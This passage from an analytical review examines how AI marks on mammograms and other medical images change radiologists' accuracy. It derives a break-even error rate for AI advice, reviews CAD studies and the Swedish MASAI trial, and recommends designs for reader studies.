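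An American experiment on drug doses supports the same conclusion. According to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, 2,000 adults each read about a doctor who had followed or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of a chemotherapy drug, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of the standard dose, but not for rejecting a recommendation of an unusual one. Radiologists who hear of such results could reasonably conclude that agreeing with the software is safer.

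In a hypothetical example, a radiologist considers missing a cancer 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary CT, so she orders a CT whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above about 5%. If the software has reported "Abnormal" and the report stays on file, missing a cancer becomes 40 times as bad for her, because the file would count against her. She now orders a CT whenever she thinks the chance is above about 2.5%, so she scans a patient with a shadow that she gives a 4% chance of being cancer, which she would not have done without the report.

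If the software has reported "Normal", the record may protect the radiologist in court, because jurors may forgive a doctor who agreed with it. If that lowers the harm to her from a missed cancer to 10, she will order a CT only when she thinks the chance of cancer is above 10%, so she won't order one for a shadow she puts at 7%. In both cases her decision moves toward the software's answer, but her opinion of the shadow stays the same.

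Among these experiments, only Bernstein and colleagues measured this effect directly, by comparing results kept on file with results deleted. Both kinds of error were more common when the result stayed on file, as this reasoning predicts, but the differences were small and only the one for unneeded CTs was significant. The size of the effect in a hospital, where radiologists can be sued, is unknown. Better explanations and displays would do little to reduce it, because they are designed to change what the radiologist believes about the image.

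## Calculating the net effect on the assisted reader

AI output that pulls readers toward its answer helps them when the answer is right and harms them when it is wrong. Its net effect on their accuracy, compared with reading alone, depends on the size of the help, the size of the harm and how often the software is wrong.

### Gain, loss and the break-even error rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of cases on which its output is wrong. Let g be the gain, in percentage points, over unaided accuracy on the cases that the AI gets right, and h the loss on the cases that it gets wrong. The net change in accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each happens:

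net change = (1 − e) × g − e × h

With a perfect AI, the net change is simply g. Each extra percentage point of AI errors moves one case in a hundred from gain to loss, which costs (g + h) / 100 points of accuracy. The net change reaches zero when (1 − e) × g equals e × h, and solving for e gives:

break-even error rate = g / (g + h)

If the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate, readers would do better alone. For example, the break-even rate is 10% if h is nine times as large as g.

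Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used almost the same formula for older mammography software. They compare readers' misses when the software fails with their misses when it succeeds, and warn that this difference does not necessarily show how readers would perform without the software. In the terms used here, the fall in accuracy with wrong advice, compared with right advice, equals g + h if the cases with right and wrong advice are equally hard. A study with no unaided reading can therefore estimate the denominator of the break-even fraction, but not the numerator.

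### Missed cancers on mammograms

The best available value of h for missed cancers is 32 points, the fall in median sensitivity that Taib and colleagues measured in Nottingham. Their abstract has no figure for the gain on cancers the software marked correctly, so the value of 5 points used for g below is an assumption.

| Share of cancers the AI misses (e) | Gain, (1 − e) × 5 | Loss, e × 32 | Net change in sensitivity |
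|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 1.6 | +3.2 points |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3.2 | +1.3 points |
| 13.5% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 6.4 | −2.4 points |

The value of e has to come from cases that nobody selected for the AI's mistakes. This rules out the Nottingham set, where the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers only because the researchers chose them that way. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, ran the same company's software on 600 difficult cases from a British quality-assurance scheme. At a threshold of 10, the score at which marks appeared in Nottingham, it failed to mark 41 of 328 cancers (12.5%). *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* (2025) summarises a study in which AI missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers (14%). AuntMinnie's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection*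 reports a miss rate of 10.1%.

These three rates give net changes of +0.4, −0.2 and +1.3 points. With these inputs, the software would make almost no difference to how many cancers readers find.

That result depends on the assumed gain. The break-even rate drops to 5.9% if g is 2 points and rises to 23.8% if g is 10. If the Nottingham readers became more reluctant to recall women when they had the AI, g could be negative, and the software would not improve sensitivity at any error rate.

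The Swedish readers' results are a rough check on the formula. Their software failed to flag 31% of the cancers, so the formula gives a 6.5-point fall in sensitivity. The actual fall was about 6 points. The close match is partly luck, because the software marked some of the cancers it didn't flag and the readers discussed flagged cases in pairs.

### How the display moves the break-even rate

On chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues found that h for false all-clears was 30.3 points without an outline around suspicious regions and 18.0 points with one. If g is again 5 points, the break-even rate is 14.2% without the outline and 21.7% with it. With the outline, the software could therefore miss about 50% more cancers before its net effect on readers became negative.

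The two break-even rates are much less certain than they look. Each h is based on 20 readings, and the session with the outline always came last. Even if the unaided rate is taken as exact, the researchers' 95% intervals for missed cancers give break-even rates of 10% to 21% without the outline and 12% to 43% with it. But the radiologists also found more of the correctly labelled cancers when there was an outline (P < .001), so a fair calculation would use a larger g for that display, which would widen the difference. The researchers' figures for correct outputs are in a supplement, and using them would be better than assuming 5.

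Three experiments described earlier allow an estimate of both g and h from measured accuracy:

| Experiment | g | h | Break-even error rate | AI's error rate in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, BI-RADS categories | 17 | 33 | 34% | 27% |
| Rainey and colleagues, X-rays of the arm and hand | 13.4 | 4.8 | 74% | 43% |
| Guo and colleagues, lung pathology | About 9 | At most 11 | At least 45% | 2.3% |

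In all three, the AI was wrong less often than the break-even rate. The estimates are rough, but the measured gains are well above 5 points, so 5 may be too low for tasks that people find hard to do alone. It may be about right for experienced screening readers, who already find most cancers.

### Separate sums for sensitivity and specificity

The three rows above combine false alarms with false all-clears, which can hide opposite effects on sensitivity and specificity. For sensitivity, e is the share of diseased cases that the AI misses, and g and h come from diseased cases only. For specificity, e is the share of healthy cases that it flags, and g and h come from healthy cases only.

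The fictitious AI in Bernstein and colleagues' study missed 4 of 45 cancers (8.9%) and flagged 8 of 45 healthy patients (17.8%). Without the outline, the loss from a wrong suggestion (h) was 30.3 points for the cancers and 34.6 for the healthy patients. If the gain from a correct suggestion (g) is 5 points in both groups, sensitivity would rise by 1.9 points and specificity would fall by 2.0. Half of the patients had cancer, so pooled accuracy would fall by 0.1 points, and the software would appear to have almost no effect.

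Pooled accuracy is an even worse measure in screening, because nearly everyone is healthy. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 women have cancer and that an AI lowers readers' sensitivity by 20 points. The readers miss ten more cancers, and pooled accuracy falls by 0.1 points. If specificity also rises by 0.1 points, about ten more healthy women avoid a recall, and pooled accuracy returns to its original level.

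Cancers have little effect on pooled accuracy at screening prevalence. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reweighted its results to a prevalence of 0.6%. With the AI as first reader, specificity was 79.5%, and pooled accuracy works out at 79.6%. Sensitivity was 5.5 points lower than with a radiologist as first reader, but this lowers pooled accuracy by only 0.03 points.

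Combining the AI's false positives and false negatives into one error rate can mislead in the same way. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review covering 447,676 screening examinations, reports 10.77% false positives and 0.12% false negatives at the highest threshold it pooled. These are presumably shares of all examinations, since 0.12% is far too low to be the share of cancers missed. If six women in 1,000 had cancer, the AI would have missed a fifth of the cancers, well above the 13.5% worked out for missed cancers. The combined error rate of about 11% would be misleading because it is below 13.5%.

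A company can't lower both error rates by moving the threshold. In the British quality-assurance cases, lowering it from 10 to 4.5 cut the share of cancers the software missed from 12.5% to 9.1%. With the same g and h as before, the net change in sensitivity improves from +0.4 to +1.6 points. But the share of healthy breasts the software flagged rose from 12.6% to about 21%. Whether that does harm depends on a separate g and h for healthy women. In Nottingham, specificity on the false alarms rose by 18 points, which makes h negative. If that held in practice, false alarms would have no break-even rate, though the rise may only reflect readers' reluctance to recall.

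### Mistakes that readers and software share

The loss h cannot exceed readers' unaided accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, and the gain g cannot exceed their unaided error rate on the cases it gets right. If readers and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, both limits are lower, so the AI can do less harm and less good.

Povyakalo and colleagues found this overlap in the British trial of older mammography software. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it unaided.

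| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, unaided | 90% found | 29% found |
| 6 strongest readers, unaided | 92% found | 40% found |
| Software alone | 82% marked | 27% marked |

From these figures, the weaker readers would have found, without the software, about 84% of the cancers it marked and 55% of those it missed. This assumes that they did equally well on both kinds when the cancers were of similar difficulty. The paper gives the number of marked cancers as 45 in one place and 41 in another, and the estimate uses 41. The software could therefore have raised their detection rate by at most 16 points on the cancers it marked and lowered it by at most 55 points on those it missed. If the software's misses had been unrelated to difficulty, these limits would have been about 25 and 75 points.

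Newer software also misses some of the cancers that readers miss. RSNA reports that AI located 73 of 224 interval cancers (cancers found between screening rounds) on scans that radiologists had read as negative. It therefore missed about two thirds of them, compared with the 10% to 14% of cancers that AI missed in the studies above. Some of those it missed may not have been visible when the women were screened.

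But the software and radiologists often miss different cancers. The percentages that AuntMinnie reports imply that the software missed 15 of about 148 cancers, and radiologists had found 12 of those 15. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* also suggests a difference, giving a median size of 9 millimetres for the cancers that only the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those that only people missed. However, the researchers picked its 26 cancers because the AI and the radiologists had disagreed, so the set can't show how often both miss the same cancer.

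Overlap also gives a way to adjust the Nottingham figure. The fall from 71% to 39% means that readers missed 45% of the cancers they would have found alone. In the larger study, radiologists judged 62% of the 154 invasive cancers that AI missed to be actionable, meaning that the mammogram showed enough to act on. If readers would have found all of these alone but missed the same 45% with AI, h would be about 28 points and the break-even rate about 15%. In practice, readers working alone would find fewer, because a cancer is easier to see when one knows it is there, so the true h for ordinary misses is probably below 28 points.

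### When e, g and h depend on one another

The formula needs h averaged over the cases that the AI really gets wrong, in the proportions in which it gets them wrong. Strigini and colleagues illustrate why with invented but realistic numbers:

| | Easy cancers (90% of cases) | Difficult cancers (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Readers miss, when the software marks the cancer | 14% | 40% |
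| Readers miss, when the software does not | 18% | 90% |

Averaged across all cancers, the software misses 10.4%, and a miss by the software raises readers' miss rate by 8.6 percentage points. Multiplying these averages gives an estimated loss of 0.9 points in readers' sensitivity. The actual loss is 2.3 points, because the software fails most often on the cancers where its failure raises readers' miss rate most. An experiment that adds invented errors to ordinary cases can underestimate the loss for the same reason.

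In the same example, a tenfold cut in the software's misses on difficult cancers lowers readers' overall miss rate from 18.9% to 17.1%, although difficult cancers are only a tenth of the cases. The same cut on easy cancers lowers it only to 18.7%.

Readers may also trust the AI less if they see it make frequent errors. In that case, h would fall as e rose, and the net loss from poor software would be smaller than the formula predicts. But general distrust would not change the break-even rate. If it halved both g and h in the Nottingham example, from 5 and 32 to 2.5 and 16, the break-even rate would still be 13.5%. The rate rises only if readers become more suspicious of wrong outputs than of right ones.

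Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers would notice a change in how many cancers the AI misses. British screening readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, which would include about 25 cancers at a rate of five per 1,000 women. If the AI's miss rate doubled from 10% to 20%, it would miss two or three more cancers a year among the mammograms a reader sees, and she might never learn about most of them. If it wrongly flagged 10% of healthy women, she would see about 500 false alarms a year. Readers therefore have many chances to learn to distrust the AI's marks, but almost none to learn to distrust it when it marks nothing.

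A test set with many AI errors and many cancers can distort h in either direction, and nobody knows which distortion is larger. In Nottingham, 28 of the 60 outputs were wrong, and readers who noticed would have become warier than they are at work, making h too small. The high share of cancers could have made h too large, because readers who expect cancer find more of it unaided and so can miss more when the AI is wrong. If Nottingham's unaided sensitivity of 71% was inflated as much as sensitivity seems to have been in the Swedish test (81%, against 61% in ordinary screening), it would be about 53% at work. Losing 45% of that would make h about 24 points and the break-even rate 17%.

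### Better than the reader, or better than both

A positive net change means that the assisted reader is more accurate than the unaided reader, but not necessarily more accurate than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

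In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, the radiologists also did better with the suggestion than without it, but worse than the AI alone. An assisted reader is more accurate than the AI only if the wrong suggestions she corrects outnumber the right ones she rejects. These radiologists rejected about 22% of the right suggestions, which lowered their accuracy by 16 points compared with the AI alone. They answered correctly in 28% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, which raised it by about 8 points.

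Comparing the assisted reader with the better of the unaided reader and the AI alone matters to a hospital deciding who or what should read the images. It doesn't measure harm to the reader, because assisted readers can do worse than the AI and still do better than they would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues consider the comparison with the unaided person appropriate where a human has to stay involved, as in high-stakes decisions such as radiology. They also recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is, since a single accuracy figure treats all errors alike.

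Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone and didn't correct for it, so the 0.64 average is probably too high. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone may slightly understate how well they do together. When the two are about equally good, which one scores higher in an experiment depends partly on luck, and that luck raises the baseline.

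When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they cite, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

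People may also need a chance to learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session of 30 cases and no practice. When participants got both AI explanations and feedback, the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the studies had randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Screening readers rarely get such feedback, least of all on cancers that both they and the software miss.

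## Evidence from trials and routine screening

If radiologists follow wrong outputs in clinics as readily as they do in experiments, and the software is wrong often enough, screening programmes that use it should do worse than those that don't. Researchers have tested this for the computer-aided detection (CAD) software of the 2000s and, more recently, for AI.

### Older software in American and British screening

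Radiologists adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) quickly after American regulators approved it for mammograms in 1998. By 2008, they used it on 74% of the screening mammograms of patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Early evidence for it came mostly from laboratory tests of how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms.

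In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, reported that CAD had not made ordinary clinics more accurate, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. The team linked 429,345 screening mammograms, taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, to records of later cancer diagnoses. After seven of the facilities started using CAD during those years, their specificity fell by three percentage points and they performed about 20% more biopsies per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, but that could easily be chance (P = .32), because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer.

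False alarms did harm in these clinics, because the fall in specificity means about 30 more needless recalls for every 1,000 healthy women. The American radiologists had cleared nine out of ten healthy women before CAD arrived, so false marks could cause far more mistakes there than in Nottingham. Fenton's team also estimated that a radiologist saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer.

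Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with digital mammograms, which had replaced film, and with radiologists who had had time to get used to the software. They used 625,625 examinations that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four fifths of the examinations with CAD.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team: seven facilities, before → after adopting CAD | 80.4% → 84.0% | 90.2% → 87.2% |
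| Lehman and colleagues: all radiologists, without → with CAD | 87.3% → 85.3% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues: 107 radiologists who worked both ways, without → with CAD | 89.6% → 83.3% | 89.6% → 90.7% |
| British trial: two readers → one reader with CAD | 87.7% → 87.2% | 97.4% → 96.9% |

Across all the radiologists, CAD did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without it. With CAD, slightly more of these were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. It often shows up as specks of calcium, which the software was good at marking.

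The third row of the table is more worrying, because the same radiologists read both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was six points lower with it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, since this is a subgroup analysis. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD. If cancer was as common among those women as among all women screened without CAD, about 226 of them had it, and the radiologists missed about 23. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38, so the finding rests on about 15 cancers. The radiologists also read with and without CAD at different sites, with different patients.

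The British trial in the last row, known as CADET II, randomly assigned 31,057 women. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9%, against 3.4%). This result supports using CAD in place of a second reader. But the trial didn't test a single reader without CAD, so it can't show whether the software made a single reader better or worse. The 227 cancers also seem to include only those that at least one method found, in which case the trial didn't count any that both missed.

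Other comparisons favoured CAD. AuntMinnie reported on a 2008 study in which Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. But a later follow-up to the Fenton study again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

### Weak software or misled readers

There are two main explanations for why CAD did so little for sensitivity. Its marks may have been wrong so often that radiologists learned to ignore them, in which case it neither helped nor harmed. Or it may have helped radiologists find the cancers it marked but led them to overlook the ones it missed, so that the two effects cancelled out.

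Lehman and colleagues cite laboratory evidence for both. In a large reader study, CAD marks had no overall influence on radiologists. In another, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked, which agrees with the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues.

Both explanations predict no change in a programme's overall sensitivity, so that figure can't distinguish between them. Researchers would have to sort the cancers by whether the software marked them and compare detection in each group with unaided reading. If radiologists ignored the marks, detection would match unaided reading in both groups. If the software misled them, detection would rise for the marked cancers and fall for the unmarked ones.

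In an Italian experiment, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave 19 screening radiologists 120 mammograms that the original readers had passed as normal. In the next two years, 31 of the women developed cancer. The radiologists read the set alone, then again one or two weeks later with CAD. On the 16 cancers that the software didn't mark, they reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings alone (25%) and in 31 with CAD (10%). The reading with CAD always came second, so some of the drop may have another cause.

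Even so, Ciatto and colleagues report that sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%. They assumed that CAD could only add recalls, so they kept every suspicion that a radiologist had reported without CAD and added the new ones on cancers the software had marked, which gave 58 extra detections. If they had counted what the radiologists reported in the second session, the net loss of 46 detections on unmarked cancers would have cancelled most of that gain, and sensitivity would have been at most 34.3%. Their rule follows the software's instructions, under which radiologists should never dismiss a finding because it has no mark, but the radiologists evidently didn't follow those instructions.

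Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, reached a more favourable view. Eight British readers used CAD to reread mammograms from 1996, including some from women whose cancers were found only years later. They recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancers had no correct mark, which the researchers take as evidence that missing marks did not mislead the readers. However, the two original readers had found only five of those 193 cancers in 1996. Most of the others must have been hard or impossible to see, so there were few cancers that a missing mark could have made the readers overlook.

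The same data suggest that harm from missing marks might be hard to detect in practice. CAD marked 80 of the 85 cancers that the original readers had found, so a missing mark could have led readers to overlook only the other five. If they had overlooked 45% of those five, the rate in Nottingham, they would have missed about two of the 85. Fenton's team calculated that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, and detecting a loss that small would take more.

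### The Swedish randomised trial

The strongest evidence on current AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without increasing false positives and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

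The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Jessie Gommers also led the eye-tracking study of 12 screening radiologists.

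| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women (calculated from the rows above) | About 6.4 | About 5.0 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = .031), and both groups had about 15 needless recalls per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers would accept AI-supported screening as non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result only just met the margin.

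ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, which goes further than the data. The difference was about 11 cancers, roughly 82 against 93, and could easily be chance (P = .41). The researchers themselves say that the trial "was not powered to show superiority", as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes them.

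AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would presumably have been found at a later screening round or never caused harm. Each of them still raises measured sensitivity, so the rise of almost seven percentage points doesn't mean that 7% of women with cancer avoided a missed diagnosis within two years.

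Interval cancers are a better but imprecise test of whether screening misses something that matters soon. Some interval cancers went unnoticed at screening and others developed afterwards, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) explains. Based on reviews of earlier mammograms in Italian screening, Ciatto and colleagues expected that 12% of interval cancers would have been clearly visible at the previous screening, 26% would have shown faint signs, and 62% would have shown nothing. By those proportions, which date from the era of film, readers could have caught at most about 31 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and the other 51 would have occurred regardless of the software.

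### General radiologists with AI

Unlike the Swedish pairs, American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, and many aren't breast specialists. A July 2026 study in *Radiology* covered 60 general radiologists and 35 specialists using software from the company DeepHealth, according to *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). The general radiologists' adjusted detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, close to that of specialists using the same software. These figures come from *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), written by DeepHealth's communications director.

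The rise of a third is larger than MASAI's, but the evidence for it is weaker. Hall calls the study prospective. *Multistage AI-driven workflow improves general radiologist screening mammography performance*, a company abstract that appears to describe the same work, compares 235,272 mammograms read by the general radiologists between September 2021 and May 2022 with 130,539 they read between August and December 2022, after the software was introduced. The researchers adjusted for differences between the women, such as the time since their last mammogram, but anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result.

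The radiologists also used older CAD software in the first period, so the study doesn't compare AI with unaided reading. If the older software was lowering their sensitivity, as it may have done for Lehman and colleagues' 107 radiologists, part of the rise could have come from removing it. The detection rate also leaves out the cancers the radiologists missed. Finding those would require following the women for a year or two.

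This study appeared a week after the Nottingham experiment, in which readers with AI found far fewer cancers. Pesapane argues that both results are real and that they differ because of who was reading with the AI. Generalists do have more to gain than the Nottingham specialists, but the results would be compatible even if the readers were identical. The Nottingham result covers only cancers that the AI missed, while this study's detection rate covers every woman screened, and the AI was right about most of them.

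### How a good trial result can hide a large loss

MASAI's overall sensitivity doesn't show whether the AI made radiologists worse at finding the cancers it left unmarked. Suppose the AI left 10% of cancers unmarked. By the formula for the net effect on the assisted reader, the 6.7-point gain in sensitivity could have come from a gain of 7.4 points on the marked cancers and no loss on the unmarked ones, or from a gain of 11 points on the marked cancers and a loss of 32 points, as in Nottingham, on the unmarked ones.

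In the second case, radiologists would have overlooked about 13 of the roughly 420 cancers in the AI group because of the missing marks. AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers than standard reading did, so those 13 would not have stood out. (The comparison here is with two readers, not with one reader alone, so the gains and losses are not quite the same quantities as in the reader studies.)

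The two cases would lead to different results if the software got worse. If a new mammography machine raised the share of unmarked cancers from 10% to 20%, the benefit would shrink to 5.9 points in the first case and 2.4 points in the second. At 30%, the benefit would still be 5.2 points in the first case, but in the second the software would lower sensitivity by 1.9 points. A hospital that knows only MASAI's overall result can't tell which to expect.

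### What the trials leave out

The most direct evidence would be a count of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologist using it missed, and an estimate of how many the radiologist would have found alone. None of these trials and clinic studies reports this. The MASAI researchers must have the data for the count, because the software scored every mammogram in the AI group, including those of the 82 or so women who later had interval cancers. They could sort these cancers by whether the software had marked them, then have radiologists reread the mammograms with unmarked cancers without AI, mixed in with other mammograms, to see how many they find.

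*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 screening examinations, which provides the closest recent figure. If radiologists had not read the examinations that the AI rated as low risk, they would have read about 70% fewer and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The study was retrospective, so it doesn't show how radiologists react to the AI's output. But readers had found these cancers in examinations that the AI rated as low risk, so a false all-clear could lead readers to miss them. If radiologists with AI missed 45% of them, as in Nottingham, they would miss about 1.2% of the cancers that screening now finds. The loss would be larger with a product that flagged fewer examinations.

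Trials also test a whole workflow, and the software's marks are only one part of it. In MASAI, a cancer that the AI failed to recognise would probably have had a low score and gone to a single radiologist, so the mistake would have removed the second reader as well as the mark. Interval cancers didn't clearly increase under those conditions, which is reassuring. But the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from having two radiologists concentrate on the high-scoring mammograms. MASAI also didn't test showing the marks to a lone reader without sorting the mammograms first. The DeepHealth workflow has several stages too, and if a later stage catches some of the first radiologist's misses, the workflow's detection rate is weak evidence of how that radiologist responds to wrong outputs.

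Finally, the results apply to the software that the radiologists used at the time. Women in MASAI had their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. The DeepHealth mammograms were also about four years old when the study appeared, if the company's abstract describes the same data. Such delays are hard to avoid because researchers have to wait for interval cancers, and a company may have changed its software several times by then. A newer version probably misses fewer cancers, but the trial didn't test one, and it didn't measure how radiologists respond to the cancers that a newer version still misses.

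## Testing assisted readers before acceptance

A hospital or regulator deciding on a product now can't wait years for a trial like MASAI, so it needs a reader study that it can finish in months. The study should measure how much accuracy readers gain when the software is right separately from how much they lose when it is wrong, because nobody can predict from a single average what will happen if the software starts to err more often.

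### Two tests that miss the loss

The simplest test measures the software's accuracy without anyone using it. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, evaluated software meant to help pathologists find and grade prostate cancer. The software and 11 pathologists assessed the same 150 biopsy slides, but the pathologists did not see its output. The software found all 109 cancers, including two that the pathologists' majority verdict missed, and correctly identified 38 of the 41 benign slides.

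Its grade matched the reference on only 57 of the 109 cancers, and it tended to grade too high. A pathologist using it on these slides would see a wrong grade on almost half of the cancers. The study can't show whether she would correct those grades or adopt them, which is the main thing a hospital needs to know. Saraf and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the software, ask only for further evaluation with pathologists in charge, which is a fair conclusion from their results.

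Testing the software alone measures its error rate but not its effect on readers. Two products that both miss 10% of cancers would get the same score, even if one lowered readers' sensitivity on the cancers it missed by 5 percentage points and the other by 32.

Brady and colleagues recommend that hospitals also calculate an "Enhanced Detection Rate", meaning the detection a radiologist and the AI could reach by combining their correct findings. The calculation assumes that the radiologist still finds everything she would have found alone, as Ciatto and colleagues assumed when they scored the older software. The result can therefore never be negative, however many cancers the software leads her to miss.

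The second common test measures readers with and without the software, but it uses a set with few AI errors and reports only the average. Suppose the set contains 200 cancers, the software misses ten of them, and readers' sensitivity rises by 5 points on the other 190. Average sensitivity then rises by 4.8 points if readers do no worse on the ten missed cancers, and by 3.2 points if their sensitivity on those ten falls by 32 points. Both results look like modest improvements, and chance could easily produce a 1.6-point difference in a study of this size.

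### The same readers with and without the software

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives detailed advice on reader studies for software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. The FDA says that reading without the software should generally be the most relevant comparison, and it prefers designs in which every reader reads every case both with and without it. The FDA also accepts a comparison with an earlier product, but that would be a poor choice here, because if both products lead readers to overlook unmarked cancers, the comparison could show no difference.

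In the first session, each reader should read half of the cases with the software and half without it, then swap the halves in the second. Any general change between sessions, such as growing reluctance to recall women, then affects both conditions equally. The Swedish and Nottingham experiments put unaided reading first, so they could not rule out such a change as an explanation for their results. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions and says that longer gaps may be advisable.

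A longer gap between sessions makes sense when the test concentrates on wrong AI outputs, because a reader who remembers a wrong output may repeat the mistake when reading alone. This could have happened in the lung pathology experiment. Researchers can check for it by analysing only the first session, although the result will be less precise.

During testing, readers should see the same display, at the same moment and with the same threshold, as they will in practice. The FDA lists several things that can change the result, including when the marks appear, their shape and number, and what the reader knows about the software. Brady and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists preferred to see suspected lung nodules marked on the image, but did better only with a plain text display. A good result with one display is therefore weak evidence for another, even if both use the same software.

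Software that shows its marks only after the radiologist has read the image needs a slightly different test, in which she records her own decision and then revises it with the marks. She may take less care over her first decision because she knows the marks are coming, which would make the software seem more helpful than it is. The FDA suggests hiding the marks for a random share of the cases and not telling her whether a case is one of them until she has recorded her first decision on it, so that she has a reason to treat every first decision as final.

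The readers should resemble the people who will use the product. If the company sells it to general radiologists, a test with breast specialists could overestimate or underestimate the harm from wrong output. Specialists find more cancers alone, so their accuracy has further to fall, but they may be better at resisting a wrong output. The FDA also warns that a small group of readers from one clinic may not represent other users. For practice, Dratsch and colleagues showed their readers ten right suggestions in a row, and the Munich researchers showed five scans with right suggestions, which builds more trust than an ordinary introduction might. Practice cases would be fairer if they included mistakes about as often as the product makes them in use.

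The FDA recommends a measure such as the AUC as the main result, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Studies of harm from wrong outputs should make sensitivity and specificity the main results, with the AUC secondary, because a woman with cancer is harmed when a reader's decision changes from "recall" to "don't recall", even if the AUC barely changes. The FDA advises calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit decision, such as whether to recall, rather than from a suspicion score that researchers later divide at a cut-off. It also says the doctors who set the reference diagnoses should not be among the readers.

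### Collecting the wrong outputs

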